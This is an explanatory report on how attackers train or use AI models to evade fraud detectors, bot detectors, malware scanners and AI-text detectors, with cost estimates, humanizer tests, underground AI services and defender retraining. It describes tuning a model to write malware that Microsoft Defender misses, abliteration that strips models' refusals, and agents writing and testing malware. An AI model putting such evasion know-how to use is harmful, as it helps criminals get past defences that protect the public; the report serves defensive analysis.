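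The third dataset is an artificial classification problem in three versions. In the easiest version, where the two classes are far apart, the attacker with a quarter of the features succeeded at most 3% of the time against the random forest and 96% of the time against the neural network. In the hardest, where the classes nearly overlap, its success rate against the random forest rose to 61%.

The researchers also balanced all the datasets, so fraud was as common as legitimate payments, unlike in production. On the simulated data, the random forest's reported precision and recall imply that, even without the extra rule, it wrongly blocked about 4% of legitimate payments, some 40 times the rate Stripe gives for Radar. A system that had to keep false positives as low as Radar's would probably have let more of the attacks through.

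Lunghi and colleagues say that the attack is not an immediate threat to any real system. It doesn't handle categorical features, such as card type, and it doesn't account for delayed feedback or limits on how often someone can attempt a payment. However, they used the same settings for every dataset, and an attacker who tuned those settings to one target might do better.

### What the attacker can change

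In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on which features the attacker can set. In their main attack, the attacker had full knowledge of a neural network classifier and could make small changes to a record. They counted the changed records that altered the classifier's prediction and were still valid, so a card that was part Visa and part Mastercard, for example, would not count. They then froze the features that an outsider could not influence and ran the attack again.

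On a dataset of online payments, freezing those features cut the average number of valid successes from 94 to 4. On a dataset of Lending Club loans, it raised the number from 2,071 to 2,832. The attack on the loan classifier changed about 2,830 predictions either way, but a quarter of those records broke a rule when all features were available, and none did when the features were frozen. Freezing them did not hinder this attack because the loan classifier relied heavily on information that borrowers report themselves, such as income. The payment classifier relied more on information that only the platform controls.

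These counts include legitimate records that the attack turned into apparent fraud, so not every success would help a criminal. The limit on the size of changes is also statistical, and Zeng and colleagues say it doesn't represent what a change would cost the attacker in money. Still, the drop from 94 to 4 is good evidence that a classifier can be hard to evade, even for someone who knows exactly how it works, if it relies on the right features.

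Their results also suggest that decision trees are probably not safe in general. In a partial test on anonymised card payments, an attack that used only the classifier's verdicts reduced an XGBoost classifier to the level of guessing. That attack could alter every feature and make unlimited queries. The random forest's good result in *FRAUD-RLA* is therefore probably due in large part to the hidden payment histories.

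### Failed attempts leave a record

Attackers who learn by trial and error make many failed attempts, which the defender can see. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 26 million payment events at Ant International, a digital payments company. They modelled how fraudsters respond when a payment fails and used the model to find typical patterns of behaviour.

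One pattern, a kind of repeated retrying after rejections, appeared in 3.95% of payment histories that ended in fraud, 16 times the 0.25% rate among those that ended in a legitimate payment. But if 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, fewer than 2% of the payments that match the pattern would be fraud, so a company could use it only in combination with other signals. For an attacker in training, each failure can therefore make the next attempt more likely to fail, whereas Lunghi and colleagues treat every attempt as unaffected by earlier ones.

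The fraudster model in this study learned to imitate real criminals rather than to maximize evasion, and Ant uses it to produce extra training data. The study therefore has no evasion rate to compare with the others. Before the extra training, two of Ant's production detectors placed only 41% and 42% of fraudulent payments among the riskiest 2% of all payments, so a system that blocked only that 2% would miss more than half of the fraud even without a machine-learning attack.

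### Accounts that spread propaganda

Platforms that look for fake accounts judge behaviour over time as well as single posts. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) built simulated propaganda accounts from 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had taken down. A small policy chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model with fixed parameters wrote the text. The policy received information about whether the detector was still monitoring the account, but not the detector's score.

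Training accounts to attract engagement made them easier to catch, because they learned the fast, emotional retweeting that had exposed the original campaigns. Fraudsters face the same conflict, since their most profitable behaviour is also the most suspicious. But accounts that learned to attract engagement before they learned to evade detection kept their lead in engagement afterwards.

A detector trained only on the old campaigns missed nearly three times as many of the adaptive accounts as one trained on adaptive ones, at a similar false-alarm rate. Evasion doesn't explain all of this weakness. Other detectors in the study scored 0.84 to 0.92 out of 1 on accounts run by the state they had trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on accounts run by another state, even though nobody in the archived data was adapting to the detectors.

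### How realistic the attackers are

The studies differ in which of a real attacker's difficulties they include.

| Study | What the attacker learns | Late verdicts | Features out of reach | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunghi and colleagues | Blocked or allowed | No | Yes | Uses up one of a limited number of attempts |
| Zeng and colleagues | Everything about the classifier, in the main tests | No | Yes | None |
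| He and colleagues | Simulated outcome of each payment | No | Partly | Rejection stays in the payment history |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Whether the detector is still watching | Yes | Partly | Loses the account, but gets another free |

None of the payment studies accounts for delayed verdicts or the cost of lost cards. In Ant's 30-day trial, the retrained detectors caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment. We can use that figure to estimate roughly how much the price of a card could matter if we assume that each successful payment in the simulated dataset earned the attacker $25 and each blocked one cost the attacker a card.

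With both histories hidden, 4,000 attempts against the random forest would bring in about $28,000 and use up 2,880 cards, so the attack would be profitable only if a card cost less than about $10. The same number of attempts against the neural network would bring in about $96,000 and use up about 120 cards, so the attacker could pay up to about $800 per card without losing money.

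## What the training costs and whether a larger model does better

The most detailed published cost figures for training a model against a fixed classifier come from malware research. Kyle Avery's *Training Specialist Models*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, describes a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model tuned to write malware that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial scanner, would not flag. Training took two stages on eight Nvidia H100 chips. One stage lasted 13 hours and cost about $250, and the other lasted 56 hours and cost about $1,100.

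The tuned model wrote malware that raised no alert in about 8% of attempts, according to Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*. Before tuning, by Avery's rough estimate, the model wrote working malware about once in a thousand tries, and the scanner caught it. Anthropic's Claude succeeded less than 1% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, succeeded 1.1% of the time. OODA Loop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* draws on the same interview but puts DeepSeek's rate below 0.5%. Both general models date from early 2025.

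Avery has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Cobalt Strike's speaker profile, *Kyle Avery*, the speaker is a researcher at Outflank, which sells offensive security tools to companies testing their own defences, and contributes to those tools. The talk is good publicity for the firm, though 8% is a fairly modest figure to advertise.

### From dollars to operations

Two stages totalling 69 hours on eight chips come to 552 chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the whole run took at most

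$$552\times3{,}600\times10^{15}\approx2\times10^{21}$$

operations. Chips in real training runs often spend more than half their time below that speed or waiting for data, so the true number is probably under $10^{21}$. Even the upper limit is 5,000 times smaller than $10^{25}$, the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Avery paid about $2.45 per chip-hour, and prices have since gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. In October, IntuitionLabs found list prices of $3.99 an hour at Lambda and Runpod and $5.97 for prepaid blocks at Amazon. At those rates, the same 552 chip-hours would cost between $2,200 and $3,300. An attacker today might need fewer hours, but it isn't safe to assume the cost will fall every year.

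### What the price leaves out

The largest cost missing from the $1,350 rental bill is labour. Avery spent about three months on the project. If a specialist costs an employer $200,000 a year, three months of work costs $50,000, or 37 times the rental bill. Some of that work was one-off development that a second project could reuse, but someone without specialist skills can't buy the same result for $1,350.

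The rental bill may also leave out failed training runs. Windows Central gives the total spent on training as $1,500 to $1,600, which is $150 to $250 more than the two stages add up to. The difference could be failed runs or something else. Failures are common in this kind of work. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, which describes the SHADE system, reports five tuned versions of one model. When allowed repeated tries, three got at least 80% of their texts past the surrogate, while the other two got 9% and none past it. SHADE's developers had also discarded versions that wrote the same word over and over or barely learned anything. If an attacker needs five or ten runs to get a good one, the price would be five or ten times as high.

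An attacker also needs access to the target, which means somewhere to run the scanner and a licence to use it or, for a text detector, paid queries. This access can cost more than the chips. Originality charges $1,000 to score 10,000 short passages with its more expensive detector, enough to rent an H100 for 250 hours at Lambda's rate.

Finally, someone else paid to train the original model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. If the developer of a 7-billion-parameter model trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total would be

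$$6\times(7\times10^{9})\times10^{13}=4.2\times10^{23}$$

operations, at least 200 times what Avery's tuning took. The attacker gets all of this free with the download. It matters for anyone who wants to count the computing behind an attack, because the attacker's own share can be well under 1% of it.

### What an 8% success rate means in use

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of failures before the first success is $(1-p)/p$. For $p=0.08$ that is 11.5. An attacker would need nine attempts for a better-than-even chance of one success, and 28 for a 90% chance. In a test, the failures cost a little computer time. In a company's network, each can raise an alert, and the security team may respond to the first one. (Some failures will be programs that don't run at all, which an attacker can throw away beforehand.)

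How much this hurts the attacker depends on what the defender does with the alerts. Suppose that each failure gets the attacker shut out with probability $d$. An attempt then succeeds with probability $p$, ends the attack with probability $(1-p)d$, or fails without consequences, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before being shut out is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

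| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Model that succeeds 8% of the time | Model that succeeds 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 15% | 2% |
| 10% | 47% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 50% |

If the defender acts on every alert, the tuned model is eight times as likely to succeed as a general model that succeeds on 1% of attempts, but it still usually fails. If the defender ignores 99 in 100 alerts, the tuned model nearly always succeeds, but the general model succeeds half the time, so tuning less than doubles the chance of success. Tuning is most useful between these extremes.

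The formula can overstate the attacker's chances because a single model's attempts tend to resemble each other. If the scanner catches one, it will probably catch others like it, so a run of failures may be much longer than 11.5 attempts. Even if an attempt raises no alert, the malware still has to do its job without anyone noticing.

Attackers succeed much more often when they can check their attempts in private. For example, SHADE's evasion rate against its surrogate rose from 59% to 98.5% when it could keep the best of up to ten tries. An attacker with a private copy of the target that is guaranteed to behave like the real one could likewise turn an 8% success rate per attempt into near-certain success by discarding about a dozen failures each time. A published evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the defender would have seen the failures.

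### Cheaper training against text detectors

Attacks on text detectors have cost far less than Avery's. The table lists the training time and, where a study reports it, the cost.

| Work | Size of tuned model | Training time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicks and colleagues | 7 billion | Less than a day | Under $150 in queries, at commercial prices |
| David and Gervais | 3 billion | 16 hours for each of six versions | Not given |
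| *GradEscape* | 139 million | Under 50 minutes | About $10 in queries per dataset, for Sapling |
| *MASH* | Small enough to run in 3 GB of memory | About 7.5 hours for each kind of text | Under $20 in queries for all commercial tests |
| *StealthRL* | 4 billion | Not given | Free credits |
| Avery | 7 billion | 69 hours | About $1,350 in chip rental |

MASH's developers used a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card released in 2020. At peak speed, the card could perform at most about $4\times10^{18}$ operations in 7.5 hours, roughly 500 times fewer than the upper limit for Avery's run.

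StealthRL's developers trained their model on Tinker, a paid tuning service whose owner let them use it for free. During training, the model wrote at most 240,000 rewrites of up to 512 tokens each, or about 123 million tokens. Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million tokens for training a model twice as large. At that price, training on those tokens would have cost about $54. Tinker also charges for reading the inputs and generating the rewrites, and if each of those cost as much again, the total would be about $160. Huynh, who works for the cloud company Beam, adds that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as renting chips directly for small models, so there is probably a cheaper way to do the training. The estimate excludes the trial versions that the developers trained before choosing one, and the eight graphics cards they used to run the detectors.

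Scoring the sample texts can take longer than the training itself. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) also tunes models on the scores of OpenAI's old detector, though to make their text easier to detect. Each training run took one to two hours on one professional graphics card, but scoring the sample texts beforehand took nine hours for one set of essays. An attacker whose target answers slowly or limits the number of queries could face a similar delay, regardless of chip prices.

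The savings are largest for someone who wants to disguise many texts. MASH's developers compared their rewriter with older attacks that search for a new disguise for each text. Four of these needed between about 1,000 and 19,000 queries per text, while the tuned rewriter needed none after training and took 1.7 seconds per text.

This inexpensive training improved evasion less than the final evasion rates suggest. MASH's rewrites got past the commercial detector Scribbr 89% of the time on average across six kinds of text, but Scribbr had already missed 56% of the unmodified AI texts. On news articles, its miss rate fell from 64% before rewriting to 59% after. The improvement was larger against Writer, another commercial detector, where the average evasion rate rose from 23% to 88%.

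Avery's project was the most expensive in the table and had the lowest success rate. Its task was harder, since a paragraph can still be readable after a clumsy rewrite, but a program with one wrong line may not run. The $20 and $160 figures are therefore prices for getting past particular text detectors, several of which were weak, and not for getting past classifiers in general.

### Small specialists and large general models

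In Avery's test, a small model beat DeepSeek R1, which is about 100 times its size. The gap in running costs is smaller, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Avery's explanation is that a model with only one task doesn't need most of a general model's knowledge. Outflank's *Black Hat USA Briefing*, the announcement of the talk, adds that the big AI companies concentrate on broadly useful skills such as mathematics and neglect areas they restrict, which leaves an opening for small teams.

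Restriction could also explain part of the result through refusals. A general model that refuses to write malware scores zero on that attempt, just as if it had tried and failed. GPT-5.5's refusals had the same effect in Jian and colleagues' moderation benchmark. A commercial model's low score can therefore reflect its safeguards as much as its ability, and those safeguards don't help the defender if the attacker finds a way around them.

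Evidence from the defender's side gives some support for small specialists. Constantin (2026), in *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*, reports Cisco's claim that its small models find flaws in code better than Gemini and GPT-class systems, at far lower cost. Cisco is describing its own product, and finding a flaw is a different task from hiding malware, but the claim does suggest that Avery's result wasn't specific to one task.

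Small text rewriters have also sometimes beaten larger ones. GradEscape's rewriter beat the much larger DIPPER while using 2.5 GB of graphics memory, compared with DIPPER's 43.5 GB. But DIPPER is a general paraphraser, so this is another comparison between a specialized model and a general one.

MASH comes closer to isolating the effect of size, because it re-ran an earlier tuning attack for comparison using models of different sizes. A version with 0.5 billion parameters evaded detection more often than versions with 3 billion or more. MASH suggests that the smaller model may simply have added more noise to the text. The smaller model's results support this explanation, because its rewrites scored very badly for quality and still evaded the detector Binoculars only 2% to 8% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that small models are better at evasion, and it gives no reason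 to think they produce more usable text.

Larger models have a clearer advantage when none of the models has been trained for the task. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gave five general models the same fixed set of strategies for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, attacked better than the weaker ones. The paper concludes that skill at this kind of attack correlates with skill in other areas of cybersecurity. But the target was an AI agent rather than a classifier, and it also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, so that model may have had an advantage from attacking a copy of itself.

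In the moderation benchmark, too, DeepSeek's model did far better than a 32-billion-parameter model. In the 2026 detector contest, larger models that were only prompted finished ahead of SHADE's small tuned model.

Larger models also seem to produce better text. MASH uses GPT-5 to repair the language of its rewrites, and was also tested with two small open models in that role. On an automatic measure of readability, the average score was 0.47 before repair, 0.63 with the better of the small models (7 billion parameters) and 0.67 with GPT-5. GPT-5 also stayed closer to the original's meaning, scoring 0.89 against 0.86. The small model achieved most of the gain in readability, so an attacker who used it to avoid a commercial service would lose only a little quality.

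Most of these results are consistent with training and size both helping. A trained small model can beat an untrained large one, as in Avery's test, and a large model beats a small one when neither has been specially trained. Few comparisons use small and large models that have both been trained, partly because of the cost. *Humanizing the Machine* (2024) judged it impractical to tune a 70-billion-parameter model against detectors, and instead tuned a small model to steer the large one's output. It also proves that, in the ideal case, the combination behaves like a large model that has been tuned directly, so an attacker may not have to choose between training and size.

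"Impractical" may be too strong for a well-funded attacker. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as many operations per token. On that basis, a run like Avery's with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $22,000 to $33,000 at the October 2026 prices. That is a lot for a university group or a petty criminal, but less than the cost of the three months of specialist labour that Avery's project took.

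Nobody seems to have repeated Avery's comparison with 2026 models. General models have become much better at programming since early 2025, so an unrestricted one would very likely score above 1% now. The small open models available for tuning have also improved, and Microsoft has had more than a year to change its scanner. The gap between 8% and 1% could have widened, closed or reversed.

At least one criminal has relied on general-purpose tools instead. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who, in May 2026, had about a dozen AI agents write malware through a commercial coding assistant. The agents tested it on separate virtual machines against three security products, including Microsoft's. Sophos gives no success rate to compare with Avery's 8%, but the attacker later used the resulting malware to deploy ransomware.

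## What has been seen in criminal and commercial use

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a criminal training a small model against a deployed classifier. In the closest case, which Sophos described, an attacker used commercial AI agents to test and revise malware, but the model itself stayed the same between tests.

Other traces of attackers' work also point to commercial tools. Cisco's security researchers collected prompt logs from attackers' own machines, and Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, names Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini among the applications running there. (Logs from a coding assistant would not necessarily show that its user was also training a model with other software.)

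Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University studied 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) lists the attackers' uses as reconnaissance, writing malicious code, handling stolen data and extortion. Training a model to get past a filter isn't on the list, though a short news report could leave out a rare use.

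For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected about 98,000 AI-related threads from underground forums used by ordinary cybercriminals and analysed some 3,200 of them closely. The threads date from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025. The researchers found no credible accounts of language models making remote-access trojans (programs that give an attacker control of someone else's computer) harder to detect. When one user posted instructions for using DeepSeek R1 to get a malicious program past Windows Defender, a more experienced member joked that attackers like this would let a threat analyst finish work in an hour.

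People who run networks of fake social media accounts constantly have to get past platforms' bot detection, so a model trained to do it would be useful to them. On the forums, they still described doing much of that work by hand. An update to July 2026 found many more forum members using Claude, but mostly for ordinary programming.

### What underground AI services turn out to be

Sellers on these forums advertise AI models for crime. Positive Technologies and ITMO examined the leaked source code of one such service and found an ordinary open-weight Mistral model that drew its answers from public articles about cybersecurity. The model had a standing instruction to act like an AI without restrictions. The service advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, but neither feature existed. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

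Kommersant reports prices of $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models sold in this way, while CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50. If 200 customers each paid $50 once, the service took in $10,000. Avery's malware model took three months of a specialist's time, which would cost about five times as much. A service of this size could therefore hardly afford to train a model against a good scanner unless its customers kept subscribing or paid prices near the top of the range.

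Hughes and colleagues describe an earlier, much-publicised crime chatbot. When its apparent developers left the market, they told forum members that it ran on GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters, and that anyone could get similar results without them. Interest in such services has fallen since early 2024. Forum members mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the tools might do, and Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence of anyone describing success with them.

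Luciferus, which Sophos found on a hacking forum in August 2026, may be a better product. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and judged, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. When the researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple remote-access trojan, it returned source code, but they did not run it.

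The forum advertisement lists subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, and the seller's website lists different ones at about $22 to $47. The advertisement also offers a private model trained on the buyer's own data, at a price that depends on the job. This is the closest any of these sellers comes to offering the attack, but the website doesn't mention it, and a model trained on a buyer's data learns nothing about a filter unless the data include the filter's decisions.

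*Dark AI*, by BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, covers the more advanced services on criminal forums, which promise to automate a whole attack. Most use open-source platforms for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences). BI.ZONE expects such an attack to fail partway if the buyer doesn't know how to interpret the output.

### Open models with their refusals removed

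Unrestricted models are available publicly as well as from underground sellers. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged with terms such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests by editing its parameters. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), there were over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Some companies sell unrestricted models openly. Gizmodo describes a startup in Palo Alto whose latest product is a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, without many of its usual safeguards.

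Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for either. In October, the company took down a model advertised in its name as being for offensive cyberattacks. Other models that the same creator advertised as unrestricted stayed up.

Removing refusals affects whether a model answers a request, while training against a classifier affects how likely the answer is to get past that classifier. Suppose someone asks a model for 1,000 scam emails, the model refuses 80% of the requests, and a mail filter lets through 5% of the emails it writes. If training against the filter raised that 5% to 28%, as in the earlier worked example, the results would be as follows.

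| Change to the model | Emails written | Emails that pass | Share of emails that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Refusals removed | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Trained against the filter | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| Both | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

Removing refusals gives the attacker five times as many successes here, but each email is as easy to block as before. (This assumes that the emails the model used to refuse pass at the same rate as the others.)

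Stokel-Walker cites 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. Someone can remove that part without access to any target classifier, and the edited model is then equally unrestricted for everyone who downloads it. A model trained against a classifier, by contrast, is useful mainly against that classifier and similar ones.

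An abliterated model probably still writes much like the assistant it came from. If Xu and colleagues are right that AI-text detectors pick up traces of assistant training, its essays should be about as easy to detect as the original's. The thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face are therefore poor evidence of how many people can evade a detector.

Models that don't refuse harmful requests matter more for attacks that need harmful text. If a model always refuses to write a scam email, reinforcement tuning has nothing to amplify. An attacker can now download a free model that will write one. These models don't help a student who wants an undetectable essay, because ordinary models already write essays.

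### Humanizers

Evasion is on open sale in the form of humanizers, which vary enormously in how well they work.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, studied the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which ran 11 commercial humanizers on 33 AI-written texts and scored the output with seven commercial detectors. The average probability of being human ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 across the tools. Seven tools averaged above 0.7 and two below 0.2. These averages are not evasion rates, because an average of 0.8 could mean that every text scored 0.8 on every detector, or that four-fifths of the scores were 1 and the rest were 0, in which case a student would still fail one check in five.

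The researchers themselves checked whether the rewrites kept their facts. Only 20 texts contained numbers, names or quotations, and each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 7 to 13 of those texts (35% to 65%). Many of the altered quotations were not anyone's actual words, such as sample lines in an article about asking for a promotion, and rewording those doesn't make a text false. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%.

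A tool that is bad at evading detection may also change the facts in a text. The tool with the lowest detector scores altered something in 55% of the eligible texts. Across the 11 tools, the correlation between keeping facts and evading detection was −0.46, but the confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no real trade-off.

That lowest-scoring tool was Undetectable AI, which had done very well in another test two months earlier. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each of 642 published abstracts, then ran them all through Undetectable AI. Before this step, the detector Pangram missed 14% to 19% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%, depending on when the original abstract was published. Afterwards, both missed at least 96%.

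The two tests differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. One used academic abstracts, and the other used a mixture that included essays, marketing copy and emails. Karr and colleagues chose a humanizer setting meant for doctoral-level articles. The detectors also differed, and they change quickly. Karr and colleagues used Pangram 3.2, whereas in Originality's comparison Pangram 4 caught 83% of humanized texts. A buyer can't rely on one test to predict whether a humanizer will work on a different text a few months later.

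Undetectable AI made the abstracts simpler, with fewer long words, less academic vocabulary and more repetition, much as SHADE's training did to its texts. Both detectors tended to give higher scores to texts with many long or academic words, so simpler wording may be part of how the product works. Karr and colleagues don't claim to have shown this, and they didn't check whether the abstracts kept their meaning.

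Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that Gemini had rewritten from the original abstract alone, which was the study's stand-in for permitted AI editing. This is awkward for universities, because an author who had AI polish their own abstract would be far more likely to be flagged than one who put a fully AI-written abstract through this humanizer.

Wang, Zhu and Chen tested a free humanizer on 92 passages from US federal agencies. It has 12 billion parameters, slightly more than the models in most of the evasion experiments. It kept at least 97% of numbers and names but had mixed success at evading detection. The table gives AUROCs for telling the human originals from AI drafts of the same passages, before and after the drafts were humanized.

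| Detector | AI drafts | Humanized drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.44 | 0.66 |

The humanizer made the text harder to detect for the first two and easier for the other three, which had barely worked on the drafts. The best detector, Jev, is a general-purpose decision model that the researchers simply asked who had written the text. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the human passages, it still caught 57% of the humanized ones. (The researchers set that threshold on the same human passages, so a real deployment might do worse.)

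None of this shows whether humanizer companies train their models on detectors' scores, since a general paraphraser or a well-chosen prompt could produce similar results. But the companies have an obvious motive to do so, and several detector makers will sell them the queries they would need. If anyone outside research is routinely carrying out the attack, it is most likely a humanizer company.

Some companies, like Avery's employer, openly train models against classifiers to test defences. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), written by staff of the detector company Pangram, describes a study of 19 humanizers and a model then trained against Pangram's own detector. It reports that the detector withstood the attack, but because Pangram sells the detector, an independent team would need to confirm the result.

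### How much the silence tells us

The lack of a documented criminal case is good evidence only if someone would probably have noticed and reported one. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking for reports, that criminals are doing this somewhere, and $q$ the chance that a public report would exist if they were. If there is no report, the probability falls to

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Let $q$ be the chance that such use would have been reported if it were happening. If we start from even odds that it is happening, a lack of reports lowers the probability to 17% if $q$ is 80%, but only to 49% if $q$ is 5%. The right value of $q$ depends on who would be doing it.

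For a product on sale in criminal forums, $q$ should be fairly high, because sellers have to advertise and buyers complain when things don't work. Hughes and colleagues argue that anyone who could demonstrate real gains from AI would earn customers and status on the forums, so the gains should be visible if they existed. They also warn that security companies benefit from presenting small experiments as a major threat, which gives those companies good reason to publicise a case. It is therefore unlikely that many criminals are buying models trained against particular classifiers.

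A skilled group that trained a model for its own use would be much harder to notice. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the most effective users may have reason not to post, and their study covers underground forums, not organised crime groups or state hackers. A filter's operator sees only the model's output, and a scam email from a tuned model looks like any other that got through. Operators also rarely publish what their filters miss, though the user-reported posts in Jian and colleagues' moderation benchmark are an exception.

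Sophos says AI assistance often leaves no sign in the data its products collect, and that actual use is probably higher than any vendor can prove. Its analysts could reconstruct the malware operation only because the attacker had left the development system on a device they could examine.

Reports from AI companies are limited in a different way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers only the most notable attempts to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic would not directly see an attacker who downloaded another developer's model and trained it on a rented graphics card.

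Criminals may also not need the attack. Hughes and colleagues point out that new technology can cost more than the older methods already built into a criminal business, and most of the cybercrime they studied reuses ready-made scripts. In Chen and colleagues' phishing tests, choosing the right model to write the emails was enough to get most of them past one detector.

If rewriting a message by hand until it passes costs 50 cents in labour, a $160 training run, the rough estimate for StealthRL, would pay for itself after 320 messages. Adding a month's work by a specialist who costs $200,000 a year would raise the break-even point to about 34,000 messages, which is far more than a student will ever write but not many for a large spam operation. That number would fall quickly if AI agents could do most of the specialist's work. In Sophos' malware case, agents cut weeks of development to days.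 With only one week of specialist time to pay for, training would break even at about 8,000 messages.

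## What happens when defenders retrain, limit queries or add signals

Those break-even points apply only if the filter stays the same throughout the attack. If the operator retrains it, the attacker may have to pay for training again, so the attacker has to recover the cost of training before the filter next changes.

Avery paid $1,350 for chips. If retraining the target makes the attacker's model useless, an attacker with the same expense must gain $45 a day to break even when the target changes once a month, or $1,350 a day when it changes daily.

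An old attack may still partly work after the defender retrains. Let $C$ be the cost of training, $T$ the number of days between retrainings, $g$ the attacker's initial daily gain and $s$ the share of that gain that survives each retraining. An attacker who trains once and keeps using the same model earns $gT(1+s+s^2+\dots)=gT/(1-s)$ in total, and breaks even when

$$g=\frac{C(1-s)}{T}$$

Retuning an existing model may also cost less than the first run. If so, the break-even gain falls over time towards the cost of one retuning divided by $T$.

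| Assumption | Daily gain needed, monthly retraining | Daily gain needed, daily retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining ends the attack | $45 | $1,350 |
| Half the gain survives each retraining | $22.50 | $675 |
| Retuning costs $270, a fifth of the first run (long-run figure) | $9 | $270 |

Avery's training run lasted 69 hours, so against a classifier that changed every day, the model would be out of date before it was finished. If the classifier changed monthly, the attacker would have about 27 days to use the model and would need to gain $50 a day. Training time matters less for text detectors, since GradEscape's rewriter trained in under 50 minutes.

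How long an attack keeps working doesn't depend only on how often the defender retrains, because the defender must first collect examples of the attack and label them correctly. If collecting, labelling and training on them takes 20 days, the attacker gets 20 days of use even against a company that retrains every night. The attacker then breaks even by gaining $67.50 a day, instead of the $1,350 needed if the attack lasted only one day.

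### Retraining on known attacks

Retraining works well when the next attack is the same as the last one. Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, trained small phishing filters and attacked them with a published method that misspells words. Their best filter's accuracy fell from 97.7% on the original emails to 96.0% on the attacked ones. After they added misspelled phishing emails to its training data, its accuracy on attacked emails rose to 98.6%.

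That last result warrants some caution because the researchers misspelled only phishing emails. The filter could have learned that garbled spelling means phishing, which would help against this attack but not against a language model that spells everything correctly. It might also flag legitimate emails from people who type badly, and the published results don't include the retrained filter's accuracy on unaltered emails.

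Another option is to undo the attacker's changes before the filter classifies the email. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) corrected spelling and split words that had run together. They cleaned the misspelled emails that had fooled each classifier and classified them again. With ordinary cleaning, four of the five classifiers caught only 16% to 18% of these emails. With spelling correction, those four caught 47% to 94%, but the fifth dropped from 85% to 78%.

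The reported precision and recall imply that spelling correction increased the best classifier's false positive rate on a later set of emails, from about 3.6% to 5.5% of legitimate emails. The attack was also not designed to get around the correction. An attacker who could query the whole system would soon find that misspellings no longer worked and try something else.

### Does retraining help against new attacks?

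Masrour and colleagues at Pangram tested AI-text detectors trained with and without humanized text. The detector trained without it caught 73% of humanized AI essays at its default threshold, and a second version trained with some caught 97%. Humanized text made up less than 1% of the second version's training data, although the researchers repeated it many times during training.

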